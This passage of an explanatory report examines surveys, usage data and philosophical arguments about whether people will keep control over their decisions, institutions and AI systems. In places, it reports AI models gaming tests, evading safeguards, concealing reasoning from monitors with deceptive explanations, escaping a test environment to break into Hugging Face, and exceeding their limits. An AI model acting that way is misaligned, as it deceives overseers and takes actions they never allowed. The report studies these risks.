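People who feared losing independent thought were less likely than those who didn't to say they would struggle if AI disappeared tomorrow (about one in five, compared with about a third). On these figures, about 11% of all respondents had this fear and said they would struggle, while about 15% said they would struggle but did not have the fear.

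### The 2026 canvassing and poll

Elon's next canvassing ran from December 2025 to February 2026. *Building a Human Resilience Infrastructure for the AI Age* (Anderson and Rainie, 2026) reports that the loss of human agency was the greatest worry in the experts' essays. The experts feared that AI would shape the information people see, predict their behaviour, and run hiring, lending and medical diagnosis systems that people could not understand or challenge.

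In the questionnaire reproduced in Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements*, 82% of respondents said AI would play a significantly larger role in daily life within ten years. Asked how far AI would by that time "influence, guide or control" people's activities and choices, 19% said it would do so in nearly all human activities and decisions, and another 37% said in most.

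This wording covers everything from a gentle suggestion to a command. A weather forecast, for example, influences people's decision to take an umbrella but doesn't control it. The combined 56% therefore measures how widely the experts expect AI to be involved in decisions, not how often people will be unable to refuse.

The experts split almost evenly on whether most people would be satisfied with AI's role, with 31% expecting more satisfaction than dissatisfaction and 32% the reverse. Even widespread satisfaction would not show that people had kept control, since many experts predicted in their essays that people would accept AI's influence passively. Of the 197 essay writers who said whether they had used a language model in writing their response, 26% had.

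The public was also pessimistic in May 2026, at least about other people. *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) found that 55% of 1,505 American adults were not confident that people would keep their ability to think critically and evaluate information, while 15% were confident. But AI users were much more positive about AI's effect on themselves. Among them, 42% said AI had improved their critical thinking and 8% said it had made it worse. For decision-making, 39% said AI had improved theirs and 6% said it had made it worse.

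One explanation is that people overestimate how well they personally are coping. The experiments on offloading found that work done with AI can look better than what the same person could do alone, and 39% of users in the poll said they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers. But the questions also differed, since users were describing their own experience so far, while the whole sample was predicting what would happen to everyone. Someone who checks an AI system's claims carefully could truthfully report a benefit and still expect most people not to check.

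### AI researchers' estimates of losing control

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, Grace and colleagues asked 661 researchers for the probability that "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10%.

Opinion varied widely. The middle half of the answers spanned 29 percentage points, so at least a quarter of the researchers gave a probability of 29% or more. These high answers pulled the mean up to 19.4%. A year earlier, when only 162 people answered, the results were almost identical, with the same median of 10% and a mean of 20.5%.

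Grace and colleagues asked other researchers slightly different questions, and asked nearly all respondents about the long-run effects of high-level machine intelligence. The table shows how much the answers depended on the wording.

| What the researchers estimated | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction or severe disempowerment caused by inability to control AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
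| The same outcome caused by future AI advances | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same outcome caused by future AI advances within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| An extremely bad long-run outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The top two results are in the wrong order. People's inability to control AI is one way for AI advances to cause the catastrophe, so it cannot be a more likely cause than AI advances in general. Yet its mean estimate was 3.2 points higher. Different researchers answered the two questions, but Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, and chance would rarely produce such a large gap between groups of this size. Naming a cause probably made the catastrophe easier to imagine.

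The mean of only 9% in the last row is odd too. An "extremely bad" outcome is at least as broad as extinction, and the researchers were told to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist, which should have raised the figure. For this question they had to divide 100% among outcomes ranging from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have reminded them of the alternatives.

Framing can sway non-specialists far more. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. The estimates were much lower when the graduates saw example odds of other unlikely events. AI researchers are probably less suggestible, but a median of 10% is still better read as "unlikely, but far from negligible" than as a measurement.

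The researchers were also worried about control over institutions. A group of 1,345 rated how much concern possible problems over the next 30 years deserved, rather than how likely they were. Of these, 79% thought the manipulation of public opinion deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 73% thought the same about authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert sees a roughly 25% chance that two of the eight largest democracies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. That would bring the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to at least four. Without assuming rapid progress, the median expert expects little change in the number of authoritarian states in that group. Those who gave higher figures argued that rapid progress would strengthen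 surveillance, censorship and repression.

### Concerns inside AI companies

On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubted that their companies could safely release their most powerful models. According to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*, one of their two main concerns was that developers reward models for passing tests, which can teach the models to exploit the tests and get around safeguards. The other was that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning, sometimes with deceptive explanations that satisfy the people monitoring them.

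IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* also reports that controlling the models during tests had become difficult and at times impossible. One researcher told Axios that models smarter than people would "be able to trick us successfully". Some staff thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated whether to keep future models for internal use only. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt the company.

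Axios spoke to more than two dozen unnamed people at companies that employ thousands, and worried employees may be more willing than contented ones to talk to a reporter, so readers can't tell from the article what share of staff agree. But its sources could describe tests of systems that outsiders have never seen. OpenAI has separately acknowledged that its models escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, so the evidence for at least one failure of control does not depend on anonymous accounts.

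### What low response rates allow

Elon University invited more than 4,000 experts to its 2026 canvassing, and 386 answered at least one question. It also encouraged people to share the link, so fewer than one in ten of those originally invited may have replied. AI Impacts' 2023 survey had a response rate of 15%. In both cases, the people who didn't reply could have very different views from those who did.

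Let *r* be the response rate, *a* the share of respondents who hold some opinion, and *b* the share of non-respondents who hold it. The share among everyone invited is

share = *r* × *a* + (1 − *r*) × *b*

Just over half of the AI researchers who answered the question about inability to control AI gave a probability of at least 10%. With a response rate of *r* = 0.15 and *a* = 0.51 of respondents giving that answer, the share among all the researchers invited could be anywhere from 8%, if no non-respondents would have given it, to 93%, if all would have. Those extremes are implausible, but a moderate difference between respondents and non-respondents could bring the median estimate below 10%. For example, if 35% of non-respondents would have given a probability of at least 10%, the overall share would be 37%.

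The usual formula gives the 540 replies to the 2023 canvassing a margin of error of about 4 percentage points, but it assumes that respondents were drawn at random from a larger group. Nobody has a complete list of technology experts to draw from, so collecting more replies would not make the sample random.

Müller and Bostrom's survey of 2012 and 2013 shows how response rates can affect a result. They asked four groups about the long-run impact of high-level machine intelligence. Of the people invited because they had attended conferences on general AI, 65% replied, and they gave an existential catastrophe an average probability of 24%. Only 10% of the invited members of a Greek AI association replied, and their average was 6%. The overall average was 18%, but it would have been about 12% if each group had been weighted by the number of people invited.

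People who choose to attend an event on AI risk can differ even more from AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey at Harvard University with a question adapted from AI Impacts. Before the event, the median answer was between 40% and 60%, compared with 5% among the researchers. The wording differed slightly and the survey took place more than two years later, but the main reason for the large gap is probably who attended.

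AI Impacts' figures deserve more weight than those from Elon University's canvassings because AI Impacts tried to reach everyone who had recently published at six leading venues. It described the topic only vaguely in the invitation, offered $50 for taking part, and found no sign that non-response had greatly affected the results it checked. The canvassings are better suited to collecting arguments. For example, the observation that people rarely change a search engine's default settings is just as useful however many experts would have made it. Changes in percentages between canvassings mean little, because Elon changes both the questions and the people it invites. It had added about 2,000 of its 2026 invitees to its database only a few months earlier.

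The public polls are more representative. Elon's July 2025 poll used a panel recruited mainly by drawing home addresses at random, and had a margin of error of 3.5 percentage points. The poll is therefore good evidence of what American adults expected, but not of whether they were right.

### Which disagreements are real

The table groups the main results by the kind of control they concern.

| Respondents and subject | Result |
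|---|---|
| **Control over one's own decisions** | |
| Experts, 2022: systems in 2035 will let people easily control most decisions | 56% said no |
| American adults, July 2025: effect of AI on individual agency by 2035 | 49% mostly negative, 11% mostly positive |
| Americans, late 2025: losing the ability to think independently | 56% feared it |
| Experts, 2025–26: AI will influence, guide or control most or nearly all activities and decisions | 56% agreed |
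| **Control over institutions** | |
| AI researchers, 2023: authoritarian rulers using AI to control populations | 73% substantially or extremely concerned |
| Expert panel: two more large authoritarian economies by 2040 if AI progress is rapid | About a 25% chance |
| **Control over AI systems** | |
| AAAI panel, 2009: large-scale loss of control | Overall scepticism |
| AI researchers, 2023: extinction or disempowerment through inability to control AI | Median probability of 10% |
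| Americans, late 2025: rogue AI destroying civilisation | 27% feared it |
| Staff at two AI companies, 2026: safe release of their strongest models | "Many" doubtful |

The figure of 56% appears three times, but it measures a different opinion each time: a prediction about design, a fear, and a prediction about how widely AI will be used. These figures are shares of people, so they should not be compared with the AI researchers' 10%, which is a probability. If every researcher thought there was a 10% chance of catastrophe, none of them would expect it to happen.

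For the same reason, AI researchers may have changed their minds less since 2009 than the table suggests. A panel member who thought there was a 10% chance of losing control could reasonably have been called sceptical. The AAAI panel also considered any large-scale loss of control, whereas AI Impacts asked only about losses that would end in extinction or permanent disempowerment.

Experts and the public seem to disagree about decision-making. Elon University asked both groups about this trait in the same future year, in surveys about six months apart, and the experts leaned positive while the public was negative by three to one. Some of the gap may be due to which experts chose to reply. The university's *Poll* notes that the public was also considerably more negative than the experts about curiosity and creativity, so the disagreement extends to whether AI will make people more capable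 at all. Both groups expected mostly harm to agency.

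## What records of AI in use show about who decides

Companies that sell AI systems have begun to publish analyses of how people use them, which give some evidence of what people delegate. In personal conversations, people rarely handed their judgement over to a chatbot completely, but they tended to rate conversations that carried this risk favourably. In technical work, people still set most of the goals, while AI agents choose most of the steps and finish a growing share of tasks without help.

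### Handing personal decisions to a chatbot

Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. To protect users' privacy, they had AI models read the conversations. A small model first removed those of little relevance, such as purely technical requests, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model then rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks: that users would form false beliefs, that they would let the AI make moral judgements for them, and that they would leave it to make or carry out decisions that depended on their own values.

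For the last of these, asking "should I send this now?" counted as mild, regularly delegating significant decisions as moderate, and outsourcing many decisions across different parts of life as severe. The ratings measure potential harm because a transcript rarely reveals what a person values. A doctor who controls a patient's prescriptions has similar power, which does no harm if the doctor acts in the patient's interests. The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm, such as a user who regretted following the AI's advice.

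| Finding | Share of conversations |
|---|---|
| Severe risk of false beliefs | 0.076% |
| Signs that the user had adopted a false belief | 0.048% |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% |
| Any moderate or severe risk, relationships and lifestyle | About 8% |
| Any moderate or severe risk, health | About 5% |
| Any moderate or severe risk, software development | Under 1% |

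About 40% of the conversations were about software, so the overall rates understate the risk in conversations about people's private lives. At a rate of 0.076%, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would still have 76,000 with a severe risk of false beliefs.

When people delegated actions, the AI most often wrote a complete script. Some users asked for romantic messages word for word, along with instructions on when to send them, and came back for the next message after each reply. A few later regretted sending them, saying things like "it wasn't me". The chatbot seldom pressured users, who typically asked for its verdict or instructions and accepted the answer.

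The rates are less precise than they look. More than 95% of the larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but an error of one level matters when severe cases are so rare. If there were ten moderate conversations for every severe one, and the model rated 5% of the moderate ones as severe, a third of its severe ratings would be wrong. Undercounting is also likely, because the first model discarded about a tenth of the relevant conversations and people who regret a decision may never go back and tell the chatbot.

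To find out what users thought of such conversations, Sharma and colleagues examined a separate set of more than 500,000 that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users had evidently acted against their own values, but above average when they had adopted false beliefs. People can regret a message they sent, but they are unlikely to complain about a false belief while they still hold it.

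These ratings could cause trouble if a company used them to train its chatbot. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which predicts the answers people will like and helps train chatbots, on 360 prompts designed to invite this kind of dependence. Choosing the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common, so training of this kind would not have made the problem much worse or corrected it.

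The share of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot had changed, people had become more willing to confide in it, or different people had started leaving ratings.

### How long agents work without a person

An AI agent can run programs, edit files and send messages, so it can do a lot before anyone checks its work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) measured how long the company's coding agent, Claude Code, worked on an instruction before it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The median was about 45 seconds, but the longest one in a thousand of these stretches lasted more than 45 minutes in early January 2026, up from less than 25 minutes about three months earlier. These longest stretches then became somewhat shorter as the number of users doubled.

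How long an agent runs is a crude measure of its independence. A faster agent does the same work in less time, and the length of a run doesn't show whether the user was watching.

People also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. New users let it act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while people who had used it about 750 times did so in more than 40%. Yet experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving every action to watching and stepping in when necessary. That is plausible, but experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, on which people interrupt more often. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest.

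Anthropic also examined nearly a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of them, and only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer. Human involvement fell from 87% of actions on the simplest tasks to 67% on the most complex, which are the hardest to check. Some customers may have reviewed the results later, which Anthropic could not see.

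Those figures are from last winter, and agents have since taken on more work. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work by mid-August. Over the preceding six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours still needed at least one human intervention.

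The November instalment of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Success also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded alone in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

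An agent that works alone for an hour is still under human control if it stays within its limits and people can stop it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) documents tests during 2026 in which some agents exceeded their limits.

OpenAI's records also contain some evidence about stopping work on a model. In August the company restricted work on its Astra model because of early signs that it might have critical hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models in the training work that OpenAI analysed fell by 59%. But researchers moved most of that computing power to other models, offsetting about 85% of the reduction. Managers could still decide which model the company worked on, but the restrictions barely reduced total training.

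### Who sets the goals and who chooses the steps

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) looked more directly at who makes decisions. An AI model listed meaningful decisions in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions and attributed each to the user or the agent. Users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and when it was finished, and about 20% of the execution decisions, such as which files to change and what code to write.

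This is close to the division of labour that Licklider proposed in 1960. But counting decisions does not measure how much each one matters. A shopkeeper who asks an agent for a program to track orders may choose every visible feature, while the agent decides how to store her customers' addresses. If it stores them insecurely, that one execution decision could matter more to her than all of her own.

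People who knew more about a task delegated more of it. The agent typically took 12 actions per instruction from an expert and about five per instruction from a novice. Sessions ended in success, with evidence such as passing tests, 28 to 33% of the time for users of at least intermediate expertise and 15% of the time for novices. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up 19% of the time and everyone else 5 to 7%.

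This suggests that knowledge helps people get what they want from an AI system even when they leave most of the steps to it. The comparison was between similar tasks, but AI models judged both the user's expertise and the outcome from the same transcript, so a session that went smoothly could have made its user look more expert. Most of the benefit came from basic competence, with little difference between intermediate and expert users.

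### What 88% of code changes can show

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported that AI wrote most of its production code, but that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Both can be true because AI can write the code for a change while a person decides what the change should do.

The same distinction applies to Google's more widely quoted company-wide figure. In April its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that AI generated 75% of new code, up from 25% in 2024 (Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026)). That figure measures who writes the code. He also described engineers supervising teams of agents, which is closer to the question of control, but gave no figure for how closely they supervise them. Meta was aiming for a similar share of AI-generated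 code by the middle of the year, and once a percentage becomes a target, staff have a reason to raise it whether or not doing so improves their work.

The 88% figure is better evidence about control, since it shows that a person was involved at some point in most changes. But "steer or contribute" could cover anything from designing a whole feature to correcting one line. The figure also doesn't show whether the person could have rejected the change, or how much the other 12% mattered. Those could be routine updates that nobody needs to check, or could include changes to the software that monitors the agents.

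The percentage can also stay the same while supervision gets weaker. Suppose a team makes 1,000 changes a week, 88% of them involve a person, and its engineers spend 20 minutes on each of those 880. If agents raise the total to 5,000, the percentage stays at 88%, and the engineers have no more time, they can spend only four minutes on each of 4,400 changes. The number of changes that involve nobody rises from 120 to 600.

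### Approving something without understanding it

Engineers have already run into this shortage of time. Boonstra (2026), a software engineer at Google, writes that AI moved the bottleneck in her team's work from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. She describes producing one enormous set of changes for her team's own agent. A colleague can approve such a set with one click, and the approval would look the same in a log whether the review took a day or a minute. Some trials suggest that delegation erodes people's own skill, so reviewers may also get worse at spotting errors.

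Usage records contain much less information about institutions. Sharma and colleagues note that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. This does not show that AI changed what any of them argued for.

An older case involving a simpler system is better documented. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authority used to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of error or fraud. Officials had to review the high-scoring applications by hand, but the system gave them no reason for the score. Not having Dutch nationality could raise an applicant's score. The authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. The model was only part of the cause, since the authority also made parents repay entire benefits over small mistakes.

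Every one of those reviews would count as human involvement under the measures that AI companies now publish. The officials had the applications and the authority to clear them, but they lacked the information needed to disagree with the score. The parents had even less control over the outcome, and a record of how officials used the system would not include them.

### What users would have done without AI

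A log records what a person did with AI, but not what they would have done without it. If a man asks a chatbot whether to leave his job and then resigns, the chatbot may have persuaded him, or he may have already decided and wanted support. Suppose 60% of the people who ask this question resign, and 60% would have resigned without the chatbot. The log would look the same whether the chatbot changed nobody's decision or persuaded some people to leave and an equal number to stay.

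Sharma and colleagues also saw each conversation in isolation, so they could not see what happened after a person asked for advice, or whether that person had also talked to a friend. Beacock, Xu and colleagues (2026) filled part of this gap in *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency*, an in-depth study of 51 daily chatbot users. They found that people's use of AI depended on how much they felt it increased their agency. But the high ratings from users who had adopted false beliefs suggest that a feeling of greater agency is weak evidence of control.

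### Companies studying their own products

Nearly all of these figures come from companies that sell the systems. These companies choose what to measure and publish, and they can benefit from both reassuring and alarming results, because frequent human involvement makes a product look safe and long independent runs make it look capable. Two of the four people who wrote the study of personal conversations worked outside Anthropic, and its findings were unflattering, but the data covered only Anthropic's chatbot. People who use other chatbots may delegate more or less.

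Anthropic acknowledges that AI companies often analyse usage to answer their own questions. Outsiders can investigate other questions using public collections of conversations, but these overrepresent casual use. In a pilot programme, Anthropic let three outside institutions design and run their own studies of how people use Claude, with the same privacy-preserving tool that its staff use.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR has proposed having independent researchers lead or review the investigation when an agent causes a serious incident. They would be allowed to run the models involved and analyse their training data. Usage logs can record that a person approved an agent's action, but investigators would need this kind of access to work out why the agent took it.

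## Arguments over whether greater intelligence would preserve human control

Trials and usage records cover people of ordinary intelligence who work with current AI. Nobody can observe how a generation of far more intelligent people would behave, so writers have to rely on assumptions. Greater intelligence would help people control AI if it sped up safety research more than the development of dangerous AI, but nobody has measured whether it would. Even people who could control every AI system might lose influence over their institutions, however intelligent they were, because governments and companies might stop needing them.

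### The case for enhancing people first

In the short essay *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2009) described human brainpower as arguably the main limit on how fast civilisation develops. He thought the wisest thing people could do might be to make themselves smarter and wiser.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, expects superhuman AI to kill everyone unless researchers first solve alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the goals people intend. According to *HIA and X-risk part 1* (Benson-Tilsen, 2025), he thinks people might manage to delay such AI for a while, though not securely, and hopes very intelligent people could use the time to solve alignment. "HIA" stands for human intelligence amplification, and "X-risk" for existential risk, the risk of extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen works on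 strong cognitive enhancement, by which he means gains of perhaps 30 to 50 IQ points.

The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

- People have to make the first superhuman AI safe before they run it, because a serious failure would leave nobody able to correct the mistake.
- They must therefore anticipate problems that nobody has seen, and more intelligent people are better at this.
- People can delay superhuman AI until enhanced researchers are ready to work on it.
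- Enough of those researchers would choose to work on safety.
- Enhancement would therefore make people more likely to keep control of AI.

On most current forecasts, the delay would have to be long, since children selected as embryos could not begin research until about 2050.

In support of the argument, Benson-Tilsen says that good outcomes usually require more knowledge than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut into a patient, but a surgeon has to know where to cut and what to do next. He also thinks that people who only want to make AI more powerful can fail and try again, while people who want to make it safe may get only one attempt, in which case they would have to rely on theory. He expects greater intelligence to help most with theory.

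Developers learn something from the failures of weaker systems. For example, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, investigators could study what had gone wrong. If such lessons carry over to superhuman AI, people will need less foresight than Yudkowsky and Benson-Tilsen suppose. But they might not carry over, because a system that can deceive its overseers poses a problem that weaker systems never did.

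It's also unclear whether more intelligent people would choose to work on safety. Benson-Tilsen's *HIA and X-risk part 2* lists reasons he might be wrong, not all of which he accepts. A reader who assumed his own IQ was 145 replied that millions of people have higher IQs and almost none are doing anything about AI risk. He concluded that intelligence may have little to do with "strategic competence", the ability to recognise which problems matter and act on them. He called this probably his most important uncertainty about enhancement. Benson-Tilsen replied that he was still thinking it through, but expected to conclude that enhancement would be highly valuable. The reader's observation is weak evidence by itself, because few people at any IQ work on AI risk. A better test would be whether the proportion rises with IQ, but neither had figures for that.

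Benson-Tilsen expects greater understanding to make distant dangers feel real. People recoil from a needle that has just been in someone with HIV, although the virus is invisible, because they understand how infection works. More intelligent AI researchers might find the danger of their own work equally vivid. He adds that if nearly all the most capable people in the field refused to build superhuman AI, the others would find it harder to justify continuing. He admits that very intelligent people can still deceive themselves. Recognising a danger also does not always make people stop. Many staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly doubt that their companies can safely release their strongest models, yet they still work there.

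Benson-Tilsen's most general argument applies Bostrom's "reversal test", which checks for bias in favour of the status quo. Hardly anyone thinks that making people less intelligent would reduce the risk from AI. It would be a strange coincidence if today's level of intelligence were the safest, so a higher level would probably be safer. But he acknowledges in his second essay that today's level might be relatively safe because institutions have adapted to people as they are, and a rapid change could disrupt their ability to regulate dangerous technology. This objection is strongest against large, sudden gains, which Yudkowsky's plan requires.

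### Speeding up safety and danger together

Some enhanced people would work on making AI more powerful. Enhancement could therefore hasten both dangerous AI and the means of controlling it, and human control would depend on which came first.

Let *S* be the amount of safety work that remains and *C* the amount of capability work, meaning work that makes AI more powerful. If researchers do these at rates *s* and *c*, they will finish the safety work first when

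*S*/*s* < *C*/*c*

If enhancement makes both kinds of work *k* times faster, the condition becomes

*S*/(*ks*) < *C*/(*kc*)

If greater intelligence sped up AI safety and capability work by the same factor, the order in which they finished would stay the same. For example, if the safety work would take 30 years at the present rate and the capability work 20, doubling both rates would shorten these to 15 and 10 years. Dangerous AI would still arrive before the safety work was finished, and ten years sooner than at the present rate.

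Enhancement can change which work finishes first only if it speeds up one kind more than the other. If it makes safety work *a* times faster and capability work *b* times faster, safety work finishes first when *a*/*b* is greater than (*S*/*s*)/(*C*/*c*). In the example, *a* would have to be more than one and a half times *b*.

Chapter 14 of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gives a reason to think that greater intelligence could help AI safety work more than capability work. People can solve some problems by trial and error but must solve others by foresight. Greater intelligence helps more with foresight, because even a brilliant researcher has to wait for the results of an experiment. Safety work would therefore benefit more if it depends more on foresight than capability work does.

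In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen gives several reasons why greater intelligence might help AI capabilities research more than alignment research. Blue-sky research into new kinds of AI depends on difficult ideas, as alignment research does. Regulators who can detect a huge data centre would struggle to detect a few theorists with ordinary computers. Capability researchers can test many ideas at once and combine the ones that work. Alignment researchers have fewer useful experiments to run, and may have to understand a long series of earlier results before they can add anything. Their work may also depend more on patience and judgement, which IQ measures poorly.

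He suggests that alignment would benefit most from a few extremely intelligent people, while capability research would also benefit from a larger number of moderately intelligent ones. If so, embryo selection with current scores might do more for capability than for safety, because it adds 5 to 7 points at best.

Regulation could also fall behind, because policymakers need time to understand a danger and negotiate rules, and genetic methods would not make most people now alive more intelligent. If making AI safe required ten years of research and five years of lawmaking, while capability work required 20 years of research, safety would be ready first, after 15 years. If enhancement tripled the speed of all research but lawmaking still took five years, capability work would finish first, after 6.7 years, and safety would take 8.3.

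Capability work also has slow parts, such as building power stations and data centres. If 12 of its 20 years went on construction that enhancement could not speed up, capability work would take 14.7 years, and safety work would still finish first. The result depends on which side has more work that intelligence cannot speed up.

### Risks that build up over time

Bostrom's other reason doesn't depend on enhancement changing the order. He distinguishes "state risks", which accumulate for as long as people remain in a dangerous situation, from "step risks", which come with a particular transition. The total risk of an asteroid strike, for example, grows with every year that people cannot deflect asteroids. The danger of building superhuman AI comes mainly from the transition itself, and hurrying would not necessarily reduce it, just as running across a minefield twice as fast would not halve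 the risk.

If the state risk is *r* per year, the transition comes after *T* years and the step risk is *q*, the chance of surviving both is

(1 − *r*)ᵀ × (1 − *q*)

With *r* = 0.2%, *T* = 50 and *q* = 10%, the chance of catastrophe is 18.6%. If enhancement halved the wait to 25 years without affecting the step risk, the chance would fall to 14.4%. But if the faster pace also raised the step risk to 15%, the chance would be 19.1%, slightly higher than the original 18.6%.

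*Superintelligence 27*, part of an online reading group's guide to the book, explains that Bostrom thinks present state risks are low compared with the step risk from AI. If he is right, a shorter wait brings only a modest benefit. The guide also includes an objection from Kenzi Amodei based on the "Great Filter", the idea that something prevents nearly all planets from producing civilisations that spread through space. If that obstacle still lies ahead of humanity, waiting could be more dangerous than Bostrom thinks.

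A more direct response to the inequality is to speed up only the safety work. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, traces the idea of holding back dangerous technologies while accelerating those that improve safety to a 2002 paper by Bostrom. Cognitive enhancement is poorly suited to this because nobody can decide in advance what an enhanced person will work on. Tomasik, in *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project*, shares the concern that powerful tools may arrive before society has worked out how to use them. He suggests broader remedies, such as greater philosophical sophistication, that would improve people's judgement without necessarily raising their IQs.

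Enhancement could also affect how much people want superhuman AI. Benson-Tilsen hopes that if millions of geniuses were already curing cancer and ageing, fewer people would want to risk building it. But companies also want AI because they can copy it cheaply and run it all day, and more human geniuses would not change that. He also acknowledges that AI developers might hurry if they expected enhanced rivals.

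### More power for a few malicious people

In 2008 the philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu argued that cognitive enhancement could be dangerous even if nearly everyone used it well. Harris (2010), in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom*, quotes the five claims in their argument, which run roughly as follows:

1. It is much easier to cause great harm than to do an equal amount of good.
2. Scientific progress enables ever smaller groups, and even individuals, to harm millions of people, and cognitive enhancement would speed up that progress.
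3. In a population of billions, a few people will want to cause such harm unless humanity becomes much more moral.
4. Nobody can yet make people moral enough to prevent this, and nobody is likely to manage it soon.
5. Scientific progress is therefore in one respect for the worse, and cognitive enhancement adds to the problem until effective moral enhancement exists.

The concern about numbers is easy to express mathematically. Suppose *n* people have the means to cause a catastrophe, and each has an independent probability *p* of trying. The chance that at least one of them tries is

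1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each person with the means to cause catastrophic harm independently has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance that at least one of them does is 0.1% when 1,000 people have the means and 63% when a million do. Persson and Savulescu think that millions of people may eventually have such power.

However, defences could stop some attempts. If they stop a share *d* of attempts, *p* becomes *p* × (1 − *d*). With a million capable people and defences that stop 99% of attempts, the chance of catastrophe falls from 63% to about 1%. John Harris, a British bioethicist, expects cognitive enhancement to improve these defences, for example by helping scientists develop a vaccine before an engineered disease spreads. The risk then depends on whether defences improve fast enough to offset the growing number of capable people.

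Harris denies that harming is generally easier than helping. In 2009 a passenger overpowered a man who was trying to set off a bomb on a flight to Detroit, probably saving about 290 people in moments. Governments can also save huge numbers of lives by paying for vaccines. Persson and Savulescu reply in *Getting Moral Enhancement Right* (2011) that such opportunities are rare, because people can only save lives that are already in danger. Most drivers could kill several people on any day, but may never have the chance to save as many. They also note that eradicating smallpox took a ten-year campaign that had to reach every country, and that inventing a vaccine requires much more medical knowledge than spreading an infection.

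Persson and Savulescu are probably right that, on a typical day, an individual has more chances to harm others than to rescue them. But this comparison leaves out institutions. They themselves observe that laws and security measures discourage pilots, doctors and chefs from taking their opportunities to kill. Human safety has never depended on each person having as many chances to rescue others as to harm them, so the ease of harming does not show how well defences would work in a more intelligent society.

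Some dangers involve no malice. Harris cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who warned that some people will be incompetent and that one of them might cause a disaster. Making people more intelligent might prevent an honest miscalculation, which making them kinder would not. Persson and Savulescu agree that incompetence is dangerous and say they never claimed moral enhancement would be sufficient.

Harris also thought Persson and Savulescu wanted to pause cognitive enhancement until moral enhancement was ready, and argued that people would die in the meantime from diseases that faster research could have cured. Persson and Savulescu deny wanting a pause. They want researchers to pursue both, since faster science may be necessary to discover moral enhancement. Fenton, in *The perils of failing to enhance*, had raised the same possibility as an objection to their original paper, and Gordon and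 Ragonese, in *Cognitive and Moral Enhancement*, also argue that delaying cognitive enhancement could hold back moral enhancement. The exchange therefore provides little support for a pause.

Scholars still dispute whether better thinking makes people behave better. Harris argues that prejudice usually includes false beliefs, which reasoning and education can correct. Persson and Savulescu reply that people often know what is right and fail to do it. They therefore want biological methods that would strengthen altruism and the sense of justice, though they admit that such methods are not imminent. *On Cognitive and Moral Enhancement* (2014) questions whether the two kinds of enhancement are separate enough for the argument to work.

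Moral enhancement, the proposed remedy, raises its own problem of control. Persson and Savulescu concluded in 2008 that it should be compulsory if it is safe and effective. Harris objects that people who cannot choose to do wrong cannot be virtuous either, and that freedom may be worth more than survival. Persson and Savulescu answer that a person who reliably acts on good reasons is no less free than one who sometimes fails to. That may be true of someone whose character developed without interference. But a compulsory programme would also give the state power over its citizens' motives, and in this answer they do not explain how citizens could stop a government from abusing that power.

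### An enhanced minority

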